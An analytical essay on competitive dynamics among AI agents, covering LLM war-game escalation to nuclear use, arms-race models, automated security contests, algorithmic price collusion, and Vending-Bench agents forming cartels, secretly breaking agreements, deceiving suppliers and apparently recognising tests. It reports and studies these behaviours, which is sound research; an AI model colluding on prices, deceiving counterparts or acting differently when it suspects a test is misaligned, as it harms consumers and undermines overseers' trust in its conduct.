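The analogy therefore fits best where physical delays are short, as in cyberattacks, jamming and close-range missile defence. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describe a hypothetical spiral between two states' cyber agents. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks get it into more networks, while the defending agent learns that striking back protects its network better than passive defence. The spiral requires no hostile intent beyond the goals the two states gave their agents.

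### What people did with imaginary machines

In 2020, RAND, an American research organisation, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which includes a war game about fast autonomous weapons. The lead author, Yuna Wong, described the game in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In the game, China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance its power. All four had autonomous systems.

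The players signaled resolve through how much autonomy they gave their systems. Giving a machine more control can make a threat more believable because it leaves less room for second thoughts, but it also leaves less room to correct a mistake. The systems' speed led to unintended escalation. Wong said the game changed when people in the scenario first died. The designers had wondered beforehand whether robots might simply destroy one another without anyone caring.

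RAND called the work exploratory. It was a single game, and the machines' behaviour depended on what people thought such machines would do. The game shows a plausible way for a crisis to escalate, but it can't show how likely that is.

An experiment with a comparison group found less cause for alarm. *Algorithmic Stability* reports on crisis games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, ran in early 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They all faced the same escalating crisis between two nuclear powers, but only some knew how advanced the rival's military AI was. In the opening crisis, that knowledge made no statistically significant difference to their responses. Most players combined several tools, such as diplomacy and economic pressure.

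The experiment had only 29 players, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It varied what players knew about the rival's AI, but not how much time they had or how much authority they gave to machines. It is therefore evidence against the idea that uncertainty about a rival's AI makes leaders reckless, but it provides little evidence about flash wars. CSIS itself expects gaps in knowledge about enemy algorithms to make escalation more likely once fighting has begun.

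### Language models as national leaders

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2-Chat, lead invented nations in a war game. The agents could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. Some scenarios began with an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers scored each action by how much it escalated the conflict.

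*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises the results. All five models showed statistically significant escalation at the start, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, although peaceful actions were more common. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar results in 12 newer models. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, notes in its brief on the original study that the most escalatory and unpredictable model was the only one not trained on human feedback, a standard step in making a model follow instructions. The most extreme results are therefore weaker evidence about models that people would actually use.

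Payne (2026) used newer models and longer games in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each side announced an intention and then secretly chose an action that didn't have to match it. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation imitated accidents by sometimes replacing a chosen action with a more extreme one.

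Nine games had no stated deadline and twelve did. GPT-5.2 changed most between them:

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's wins and losses against other models | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Share of GPT-5.2's games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| Claude's wins and losses against other models | 6–0 | 2–4 |

In one game, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns. On the last turn, it ordered a broad campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted only conventional attacks, citing GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out.

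Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a struggle for a regime's survival, so the scenarios may explain part of the change. The deadlines were also measured in turns, not seconds, and no model had less time to think. The games therefore tested how models respond to imminent defeat, not the effect of machine speed.

A known end also matters in much simpler games. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, every game with a known last round ended in war. When agents didn't know how long the game would last, 65% of games ended in war. That fell to 42.5% when they could also exchange messages, even though nothing made them keep their promises. But attacking an unsuspecting rival brought a larger reward than peace in this game, so the agents had a reason to attack even without fear, unlike the householder and the burglar.

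### How often newer tests lead to nuclear use

The closest large test of other models found far less nuclear use than Payne did. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked each version five times. The models included GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude and Gemini newer than those Payne used, though all eight are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

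Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers about escalation, but recommended threatening to use them in 8–22%, depending on the model. The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and in 24% of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Part of the gap arises because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 16 turns. A model with an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in 28% of 16-turn games. In Payne's games, each side used them about three quarters of the time, so the difference in counting isn't the whole explanation. The games also let hostility build up and rewarded winning.

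### What the simulations leave out

Small changes to a prompt can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless rival. In one scenario, the country was already certain to win without a strike. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended launching in 40% of runs with an English prompt, but in none with a Japanese one. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to do all reasoning in English raised the rate to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese gave a rate of 37%.

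This test strongly favoured launching. Touchent told the model that its leaders expected it to win, ruled out retaliation and didn't mention civilian deaths. Touchent also presented the decision as a move in a board game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model in real use might refuse too.

Payne's prompts also encouraged boldness by describing one leader as unpredictable and telling some models that their opportunity might not come again. The menu of moves explains the escalation less convincingly, because it included eight kinds of concession that no model ever chose. When models in Jensen and colleagues' test could reject the listed options, they did so in 19% of escalation answers, but they mostly proposed combinations of those options or conditional versions of them.

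It is also hard to judge whether the models were unusually aggressive, because few studies had people play the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, did compare models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, though the game had no nuclear options. Comparing Payne's results with history is less informative, because presidents have avoided nuclear war since 1945 but people might not avoid it in a game with nothing at stake.

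Restraint can also fail to prevent war. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), an AI security council was more restrained than a human one, but China invaded Taiwan in the game against the AI council and backed down in the game against the human council. Two games can't establish which approach is better, but they show why counting aggressive moves isn't enough to measure the danger of war.

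A simulated president is also unlike the AI that armed forces are likely to use, such as a program that tracks missiles or an assistant that drafts options for a commander. An assistant that readily suggests nuclear threats could still influence a crisis, but its effect would depend on its instructions, its information and the people reading its advice, none of which these simulations reproduced.

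### When speed and uncrewed weapons calm a crisis

Faster machines can also give people more time. If better sensors and analysis let a country confirm nine in ten attacks instead of one in ten, and missiles fly no faster, the threshold in the worked example rises from 42% back to 73%. CSIS similarly argues that writers on military AI often overlook the calming effect of better information. That effect depends on the information being right. A system that produced false alarms faster would raise suspicion before anyone could check them.

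Uncrewed weapons may also let leaders accept a loss without retaliating. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a planned retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. But players' experience in the RAND game indicated that crewed forces may deter an opponent better, presumably because putting lives at risk shows greater commitment. If losing a drone matters less, sending one to provoke a rival also becomes easier, as does shooting one down.

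### Is military AI an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argued that competition over military AI didn't meet the usual definition of an arms race, in which rival countries expand their forces or military spending unusually fast in response to each other. AI accounted for only a small part of defence spending. It is also a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and countries have many reasons to adopt it besides matching a rival.

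Scharre still thought the competition was dangerous. Even without a rapid rise in spending, a country might cut back on testing to field a system sooner, or remove people from decisions because its rival had done so. Each side could respond sensibly to the other and both could end up worse off, as with the trading firms that bought faster connections.

Kempkey and colleagues, writing five years later, do see arms-race dynamics, partly because smaller wars let countries test military AI and spread what they learn. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since they describe competition over capabilities and Scharre applied a test based largely on spending. His spending evidence is also old and needs updating, but the danger he saw in removing people from decisions doesn't depend on it.

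### International rules for autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at United Nations talks in Geneva since 2014. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement, and both the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

These talks have not yet produced a treaty that limits how quickly autonomous weapons may act or requires a way to halt them. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those statements don't cover conventional weapons or cyberattacks, where a flash war would be more likely to start.

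## Does competition keep pushing agents' capabilities upward?

In a capability race, each side's improvement makes the other side's task harder. If a bank improves its software for detecting forged invoices, forgers need to make better forgeries, and the bank then needs a better way to detect those. In a speed race, the task stays the same. When a trading firm buys a faster connection, its rivals need a faster one too, but they don't have to solve a harder problem.

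In *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, Smith (2020) borrows an example from the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs. A fox chasing a rabbit is in a race that lasts seconds. Over many generations, foxes also evolve better ways to catch rabbits, and rabbits evolve better ways to escape, so rabbits as a whole can keep up even though some are caught. Dawkins and Krebs call this slower race an arms race.

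### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described an arms race between two countries with two equations:

x' = ky − ax + g

y' = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the countries' levels of arms, and x' and y' are the rates at which those levels change. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure how strongly the burden of its own arms holds it back. The grievances g and h are negative for a contented country.

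Arms stop changing when both rates are zero, which happens at

x₀ = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y₀ = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl)

To see whether the countries return to this balance after a disturbance, let X and Y be their distances from it. The grievances cancel, leaving X' = kY − aX and Y' = lX − bY. Now look for a solution in which both distances change at the same rate r, so that X = pe^(rt) and Y = qe^(rt). Substituting gives (r + a)p = kq and (r + b)q = lp. Multiplying these together and dividing by pq gives

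(r + a)(r + b) = kl, or r² + (a + b)r + (ab − kl) = 0

This equation has two real solutions. Their sum is −(a + b), which is negative, and their product is ab − kl. If ab is greater than kl, both solutions are negative and any disturbance dies out. If ab is less than kl, one solution is positive and the distance grows exponentially.

The ratio kl/(ab) works like the loop gain of the booksellers' pricing programs. If the first country adds one unit of arms and keeps it, the second eventually adds l/b units, and the first then wants another k/a units for each unit the second added.

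Suppose two countries start with no arms and each has a grievance of 10. In the stable case, k and l are 1 while a and b are 2, so ab is 4 and kl is 1. The runaway case swaps these values.

| Year | Arms of each country, stable case | Arms of each country, runaway case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 190.9 |

The stable race levels off at 10. The runaway race never levels off, and it can start without a grievance. If both countries are contented, with g and h at −10, the runaway case has a balance point at 10 units each. The countries disarm if they both start at 9 and race if they both start at 11. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggression is defensiveness.

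More rivals make a race harder to stop. Smith points out that three countries may be unstable together even when every pair of them is stable. Suppose each country reacts to each rival with a strength of 0.6 and restrains itself with a strength of 1. Two countries would eventually stop escalating. With three, each reacts to its two rivals with a total strength of 1.2, which is more than its restraint, so the race keeps escalating even though no country has become more aggressive.

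Richardson tested his equations on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which together rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* shows that the yearly increase was close to 0.73 times the amount by which the total exceeded £195 million. The fit is striking, but it has only four points, and pressures inside each country can also make spending grow exponentially. Smith reports that later studies found limited evidence for stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan fitted better than most until about 1997, when the pattern seems to have broken down.

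Richardson said his arms race equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". This description may fit a program with a fixed rule better than it fits a government.

### Thresholds in a race

An escalating arms race doesn't always become more dangerous. Intriligator and Brito (1984), in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, modelled a missile war and found that an arms race could lead to war or to peace, depending on the weapons each side had at the start and at the end. Kugler and Zagare (1990), in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, explain this result with two thresholds of expected damage. A country won't start a war if it expects damage above the higher threshold, and it still considers war an option if it expects damage below the lower one. Small arsenals therefore deter neither side and very large ones deter both, and a race has to pass through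 the dangerous region in between. Kugler and Zagare object that the model leaves luck as the best explanation of why nuclear rivals got through that region without a war.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply the idea of a threshold to AI-assisted attacks on financial systems. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in their own names. Let c be the attacker's capability and P the defender's stock of prevention, meaning how far it has removed or hardened weak points. With some symbols changed, their equations are

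c' = c(μe^(−θP) − δ)

P' = π − ξc

The attacker's capability decays at rate δ and, without prevention, grows at rate μ. The parameter θ measures how much prevention slows that growth. The defender adds prevention at a fixed rate π, and each unit of attacker capability opens new weak points at rate ξ.

In Nagaraj and Lee's example, μ is 0.5, δ is 0.1, θ is 1, π is 0.3 and ξ is 0.5. The two sides balance when capability is 0.6 and prevention is about 1.61. If capability is 0.7 at that level of prevention, the attacker opens weak points at a rate of 0.35 while the defender removes them at 0.30. Prevention falls and capability grows faster, producing a runaway race. If capability is 0.5, the defender keeps removing weak points faster than the attacker opens them, and capability eventually shrinks, which Nagaraj and Lee call containment.

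These results are theoretical, and Nagaraj and Lee chose the numbers for illustration. Their model also assumes that the attacker's capability compounds while the defender works at a constant rate. If better AI doubled the defender's rate, the balance would rise from 0.6 to 1.2, so holding it constant makes a runaway race look more likely.

Nagaraj and Lee also compare the long-run costs of two defences, discounting future costs at 10%. Keeping detection on par with the attacker costs 5 if the attacker's capability stays constant, 10 if it grows by 5% a year and 50 if it grows by 9%. Removing a dangerous function altogether costs 2 in every case, but only because the model defines it as a one-off expense. The two measures also protect against different harms, as they acknowledge, so the figures don't show which is better value.

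### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

Simulations let researchers watch a capability race from its beginning. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned a point when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker saw any of them. Seekers earned the opposite. Neither team earned anything for using the objects. The agents trained against copies of themselves (self-play), so their opponents improved as they did.

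| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| After about 25 million | Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock them in place |
| 75 million later | Seekers use ramps to climb in |
| 10 million later | Hiders first move the ramps far away and lock them |
| After about 380 million in total | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter |
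| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

Competition in the hide-and-seek game kept producing new skills only while the environment allowed them. Baker and colleagues had expected the race to end when the hiders locked the ramps, but the seekers found a way around this because the simulation let an agent push itself along while standing on a box it was holding. The researchers doubt that the game as built would produce a seventh stage, and fewer stages appeared when they varied the surroundings less.

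The skills were also hard to reuse. Baker and colleagues compared the hide-and-seek agents with untrained agents and with agents that had trained by exploring, using five other tasks. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks. On a fourth, building a shelter around an object, they learned slightly more slowly than the untrained agents, even though they had already had a lot of practice at building shelters.

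### A language model that writes the competitors

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT and the company Sakana AI, used a language model to evolve programs for Core War. In this 1984 game, small programs share one computer memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and each tries to be the last one running. A program can overwrite any cell, including those that hold its rivals' instructions. The programs work only inside the game's simulator.

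In the first round, GPT-4.1 mini writes programs and repeatedly modifies them to beat a starting program. The best one becomes the champion. In each later round, the model evolves a new program to beat the starting program and all previous champions, which never change. Within each round, the method keeps the best program of each behavioural type, based on how much memory a program uses and how many processes it starts. Without this variety, the search produced weaker programs.

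Kumar and colleagues measured generality as the share of 317 human-written programs, none used in its training, that a new program could beat or tie in one-to-one battles. Generality rose over successive rounds in experiments that started from 96 different programs, and one evolved program beat or tied about 85% of the human-written ones.

A separate test shows why the changing list of opponents matters. Kumar and colleagues evolved a different program against each of 294 human-written programs, for a single round. As a group, these specialists beat or tied 96% of the 294, but the average specialist beat or tied only 28%.

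Programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike, doing well and badly against the same human-written opponents, though their code remained as varied as before. This convergence was weak, and Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining many runs. If the same happens outside Core War, comparing the code of separately trained agents wouldn't reveal that they act alike.

Programs within a single run also changed less in later rounds, but this is partly a result of the method. Adding a tenth opponent to the list changes it much less than adding a second does.

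### How to tell progress from going in circles

Each new winner can beat the last one without being better overall. Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by training only against the latest winner. If it starts with rock, it will switch to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each strategy always beats the one before it, but still beats only one of the three possible moves.

Kumar and colleagues counted a cycle whenever one program beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. Training new programs against the full history of champions produced 77% fewer cycles than training them against only the latest. But generality rose in both cases, so programs can still make progress in a race with many cycles.

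Scores from inside the contest don't reliably show whether agents are gaining new capabilities. In hide-and-seek, one team's gain is the other's loss, so the score stays flat whether both teams improve equally or neither improves. Baker and colleagues note that ratings such as Elo, used in chess, can show that newer versions of an agent are stronger but not whether they have learned anything new.

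A better test uses fixed opponents that take no part in the training, like the 317 programs. An agent that keeps beating its latest rival but does no better against these opponents is probably cycling. The fixed opponents must be strong and varied, because an agent that already beats all of them can't show further improvement.

### Automated security contests

The clearest capability race outside simulations is in software security, where attackers look for flaws in programs and defenders try to fix them first. DARPA, the American military's research agency, has run two large contests for systems that do this work without human help.

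In the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ran from 2014 to 2016, the systems found, exploited and repaired flaws. *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the system that won the later AI Cyber Challenge, notes that the programs in the first contest were simplified and ran on an artificial type of computer. The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source software and gave the teams access to large language models.

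Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven systems worked alone for about 143 hours. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them modelled on past ones. The systems earned points for four kinds of work:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof that a flaw exists | 1 to 2 |
| Repair that keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Correct judgement of whether a reported flaw is real | 0.5 to 1 |
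| Linking findings about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

A last-minute submission earned half as many points as an immediate one. The scoring also penalized guessing, and a system that was right only 40% of the time on a challenge lost 13% of its points for that challenge.

Results improved greatly between the semifinal and the final a year later. The table combines semifinal counts from DARPA (2024) with final results from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

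| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Repairs as a share of flaws found | 68% | 80% |

In the final, the systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair, and each successful task cost about $152.

Competition doesn't explain all of this improvement. The language models got better during the year, and the organisers changed the rules. In the semifinal, a system had to prove a flaw itself before it could earn points for a repair, which Zhang and colleagues say held back systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them. In the final, the organisers tested each repair against the proofs from every team. That rule created a small capability race, because a team that became better at proving flaws raised the standard for everyone's repairs.

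### Who gains when finding and repairing speed up?

The systems also found more real flaws than they repaired. They discovered 18 that nobody had planted. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, they repaired 11 of the 12 in Java programs and none of the six in C programs. This gap matters because tools that find flaws also help attackers, while tools that repair them mainly help defenders.

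Even when both sides speed up equally, attackers can gain if some other step stays slow. Suppose an attacker and a defender start looking for the same flaw on the same day. The defender must find the flaw, write a fix and wait for users to install it.

| Days needed | At first | Finding and repairing ten times faster | Installing ten times faster too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker finds the flaw | 60 | 6 | 6 |
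| Defender finds the flaw | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Defender writes a repair | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Users install it | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Days open to attack | 10 | 28 | 1 |

The contest measured finding and repairing but not installation, so the 45-minute average says little about how long real users stay exposed.

Defenders can avoid this delay by checking code before they release it, and attackers have no equivalent way to get ahead. In the final, 32 of the 48 scored challenges involved examining a recent change to a program, the stage at which a developer can still stop a flaw from reaching users.

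Defenders also gain more from each flaw they find as they approach a complete search, because an attacker needs only one. The seven systems together missed nine planted flaws. If an attacker had a 20% chance of finding each one independently, it would find at least one 87% of the time. With only two flaws left, the chance would fall to 36%. Halving the number of flaws may therefore barely reduce the danger at first.

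Better detection may also push attackers toward attacks that defenders can't detect. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's models, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between detectable and undetectable attacks. As defenders spend more on detection, the share of effort going into undetectable attacks rises from 14% to almost 100%, and the harm from those attacks more than doubles. This too is a theoretical result with illustrative numbers, and it would weaken if failed attacks led some attackers to give up.

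Neither the contest results nor these models show which side is gaining more in practice. The contest had no hostile attackers, and Nagaraj and Lee don't estimate how fast attackers' capability is growing, although their thresholds depend on it. They also warn against judging the balance from past incidents. In their model, most recorded attacks come from criminals who want money and avoid the largest shared systems, while an attacker who wants maximum disruption may leave no record until an attack succeeds.

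## Does faster competition lower prices or help sellers collude?

Two shops that sell the same product can both earn more by keeping their prices high, at their customers' expense, whereas attackers and defenders in software security gain nothing by holding back against each other. When sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication, it is called tacit collusion. Pricing programs could hinder tacit collusion by letting a seller undercut its rival within minutes, or help it by letting the rival respond just as fast.

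### Why a quick response discourages price cuts

Suppose two sellers charge the same high price and earn £100 a day each. If one charges slightly less, it takes nearly all the customers and earns £200 a day until its rival notices. A price war then begins, and both earn £40 a day from then on.

Treat the time the rival takes to react as one period, and let δ be what £1 earned in the next period is worth to the seller now. Keeping the high price is then worth 100/(1 − δ), the sum of 100 + 100δ + 100δ² and so on. Cutting it brings 200 once and 40 in every later period. Keeping the price is at least as good if

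100/(1 − δ) ≥ 200 + 40δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 100 ≥ 200 − 160δ, so δ must be at least 0.625.

That threshold is the same for any reaction time, but δ is higher when the period is shorter. Suppose the sellers ignore interest and worry only about a 2% chance each day that a new product will wipe out their sales. Their market has an 87% chance of surviving a week and a 55% chance of surviving a month. They therefore keep the price high if a rival would respond within a week, but cut it if the rival would take a month. The table shows how large the daily risk can be before a truce fails.

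| Time the rival takes to react | Largest daily risk at which the truce holds |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.6% |
| 7 days | 6.5% |
| 1 day | 37.5% |
| 1 hour | over 99.99% |

Sellers that react within an hour need almost no patience to keep a truce. A truce is harder to keep with more sellers. If five sellers share the same totals, each earns £40 a day in a truce, £200 by undercutting and £16 in a price war, so δ must be at least 0.87 for the truce to hold. At a 2% daily risk, they would have to react within about a week.

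When the condition holds, high prices can last, but sellers won't necessarily reach them. The condition also assumes that the rival will always notice a price cut.

### How a fast seller raises prices without a truce

Prices can also rise when every seller does what is best for itself. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) studied hourly prices of allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers in that category. Two could change a price within an hour, one changed prices daily, and two changed them weekly. The fastest retailers responded quickly when a slower one changed a price. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest retailer, and the weekly ones charged about 30% more.

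A small example shows why a slow seller might charge more. Two shops sell 4 packs an hour each when their prices are equal, and the cheaper shop takes one pack an hour from its rival for every pound of difference. Prices are in pounds above cost. If both shops choose at the same time, each charges £4 and earns £16 an hour. If instead one shop sets its price on Sunday and the other can respond all week, the fast shop earns most by charging halfway between £4 and the slow shop's price.

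| Slow shop's price | Its earnings if the fast shop stayed at £4 | Fast shop's best response | Slow shop's earnings after the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| £3 | £15 | £3.50 | £13.50 |
| £4 | £16 | £4 | £16 |
| £6 | £12 | £5 | £18 |
| £8 | £0 | £6 | £16 |

The slow shop does best at £6, because the fast shop would follow a price cut and partly follow a rise. The fast shop then charges £5, sells 5 packs and earns £25. MacKay and Brown explain in a letter to the UK competition authority that slower rivals may "give up" on price competition in this way without colluding.

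If the slow shop bought the same software and both shops again chose prices at the same moment, its earnings would fall from £18 to £16. It therefore has no reason to match its rival's speed, so the arms race seen among trading firms doesn't occur here. Sellers in Brown and MacKay's model also prefer to differ in speed.

The example exaggerates the harm because its customers keep buying at any price. Brown and MacKay fitted a model to the retailers' average prices and market shares. They estimate that the differences in speed raise average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and cut consumers' gains by 4%, compared with a simulated market where all retailers set prices at the same time. Delivery terms or loyal customers might explain some of the price gaps, so the quick responses are better evidence for the mechanism than the gaps are.

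In the model, prices can be as high as a cartel would charge if every seller uses a program that reacts to its rivals, even when the programs follow very simple rules. The two booksellers' programs on Amazon also reacted to each other, but their rules had no stable price. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), a law article MacKay co-wrote, treats high prices that arise from programs reacting to each other as a separate harm from collusion and proposes policy responses.

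### Programs that learn to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues tested whether pricing programs would learn by themselves to keep prices high. The sellers used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method of the simulated fund investors, and had no way to communicate. They typically gained 70–90% of the extra profit a monopolist could have made above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other punished it by cutting too, as in the first example, but here the price war ended and both returned to the high price over the next several rounds.

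One objection is that the programs take too long to learn. In the main experiment they needed about 850,000 rounds on average. That would take 97 years at one price change an hour, or about 19 months at one a minute. A seller could train its program in a simulated market first, but the program would then meet rivals it had never trained against.

Prices also depend on how the programs learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied programs that ignored future profits. Programs that learned only from the price they had charged could end up near the monopoly price, while those that also calculated what other prices would have earned ended up at the competitive price. The threat of a price war can't deter a program that ignores the future, so the high prices came from poor learning rather than collusion.

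The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad and colleagues used sudden changes in how stations set prices to infer which ones had adopted it. In the 2020 version of the study, margins in markets with two competing stations didn't change if only one adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did. Margins began to rise about a year after both had adopted it, which would fit programs that learn slowly. Brown and MacKay point out that the stations may have been colluding, or may both simply have committed themselves to reacting to each other.

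### Language models as sellers

The objection about learning time doesn't apply to LLM agents, which can set plausible prices from the first round. Researchers have also objected that most evidence comes from markets where every seller runs the same algorithm. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested both single-model and mixed markets, with four sellers, 200 rounds and no communication. Sellers running Claude or Gemini gained 72–79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist, and those running DeepSeek gained 24%. Sellers running GPT gained none because their prices drifted above the monopoly level.

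Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. Gemini's prices started and settled highest, and adding it made mixed markets more collusive than single-model markets of the same models. Claude started lower and followed its rivals down, so adding it had the opposite effect. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. In mixed markets, the model that raised prices gained the least from the increase, much as the slow shop earned less than the fast one.

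Since the opening price mattered so much, the models may have been sticking to their initial idea of a reasonable price rather than deterring price cuts. Lee used only each company's cheapest models, so stronger models may behave differently.

### Shopping agents that take the first offer

Buyers' agents could push prices down by comparing every offer. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested such agents in a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, with invented customers and businesses. Customers' agents searched for businesses such as Mexican restaurants, asked about menus or parking, received proposals from the businesses' agents and paid. Leading models came close to the best possible result for customers when the search worked ideally, but did much worse as the market grew.

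All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Suppose an assistant with two offers is 20 times as likely to accept the first as the second, whatever they cost. The faster seller then gets 95% of the customers. If the two sellers are equally fast, each is first half the time and gets half the customers at any price, so a seller can gain customers by replying sooner but not by charging less. Both sellers therefore have the same reason to pay for speed as the trading firms do.

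Buyers' assistants can remove this incentive by waiting a minute and comparing all the offers together, as in a batch auction. Sellers would then have to compete on price and quality again. Newer models may also have less of this bias, since the experiment dates from October 2025.

### Price wars and cartels among vending machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by Andon Labs, LLM agents run competing vending machines at the same location. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, this leads to price wars, though the agents may also cooperate and trade. In the single-player version, an agent starts with $500, has a simulated year to make money, and is told in its prompt that only its final bank balance counts. Arena agents are also scored individually. They can make explicit agreements, so their price-fixing is ordinary rather than tacit collusion.

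Several Claude models have formed cartels in the Arena. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 did so in February 2026, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still did, but less than earlier models. When Fable 5 played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 initiated price-fixing. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, according to the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

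Such agreements can break down immediately. In July, three models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, it charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report summarised by Reece (2026). If 30 customers a day had each bought one bottle, splitting them equally at $2.15 would have given each model a daily profit of $6.50, while a model that sold to all 30 at $2.14 would have made $19.20.

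The Japanese site TechFeed, also citing TechCrunch, reports that Opus 5 broke agreements 11 times in that test, GPT-5.6 Sol twice and Kimi K3 once. Opus 5 abandoned one agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't disclose this for a week, while both of Kimi K3's competitors were undercutting it.

The three models in the most recent games did not collude, though all of them deceived suppliers, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, whereas its predecessor, Opus 5, had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. GPT-6 Sol won three of the newer models' four games together without fixing prices. It finished with $10,530 on average, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

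These are only a few games, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 identified the single-player version as a test and recalled the paper about it. A model that recognises a test might fix prices because no real customer is harmed, or avoid doing so because researchers are watching. According to TechFeed, Petersson of Andon Labs responds that nobody has established whether models can reliably tell a simulation from a real business.

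### Speculators who hold back, or build a bubble together

Traders can also profit by competing less. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated speculation by programs with private information about an asset. Heavy trading reveals such information by moving the price, which leaves less profit for everyone who has it. Without communicating, the programs learned to trade less aggressively, and all earned more.

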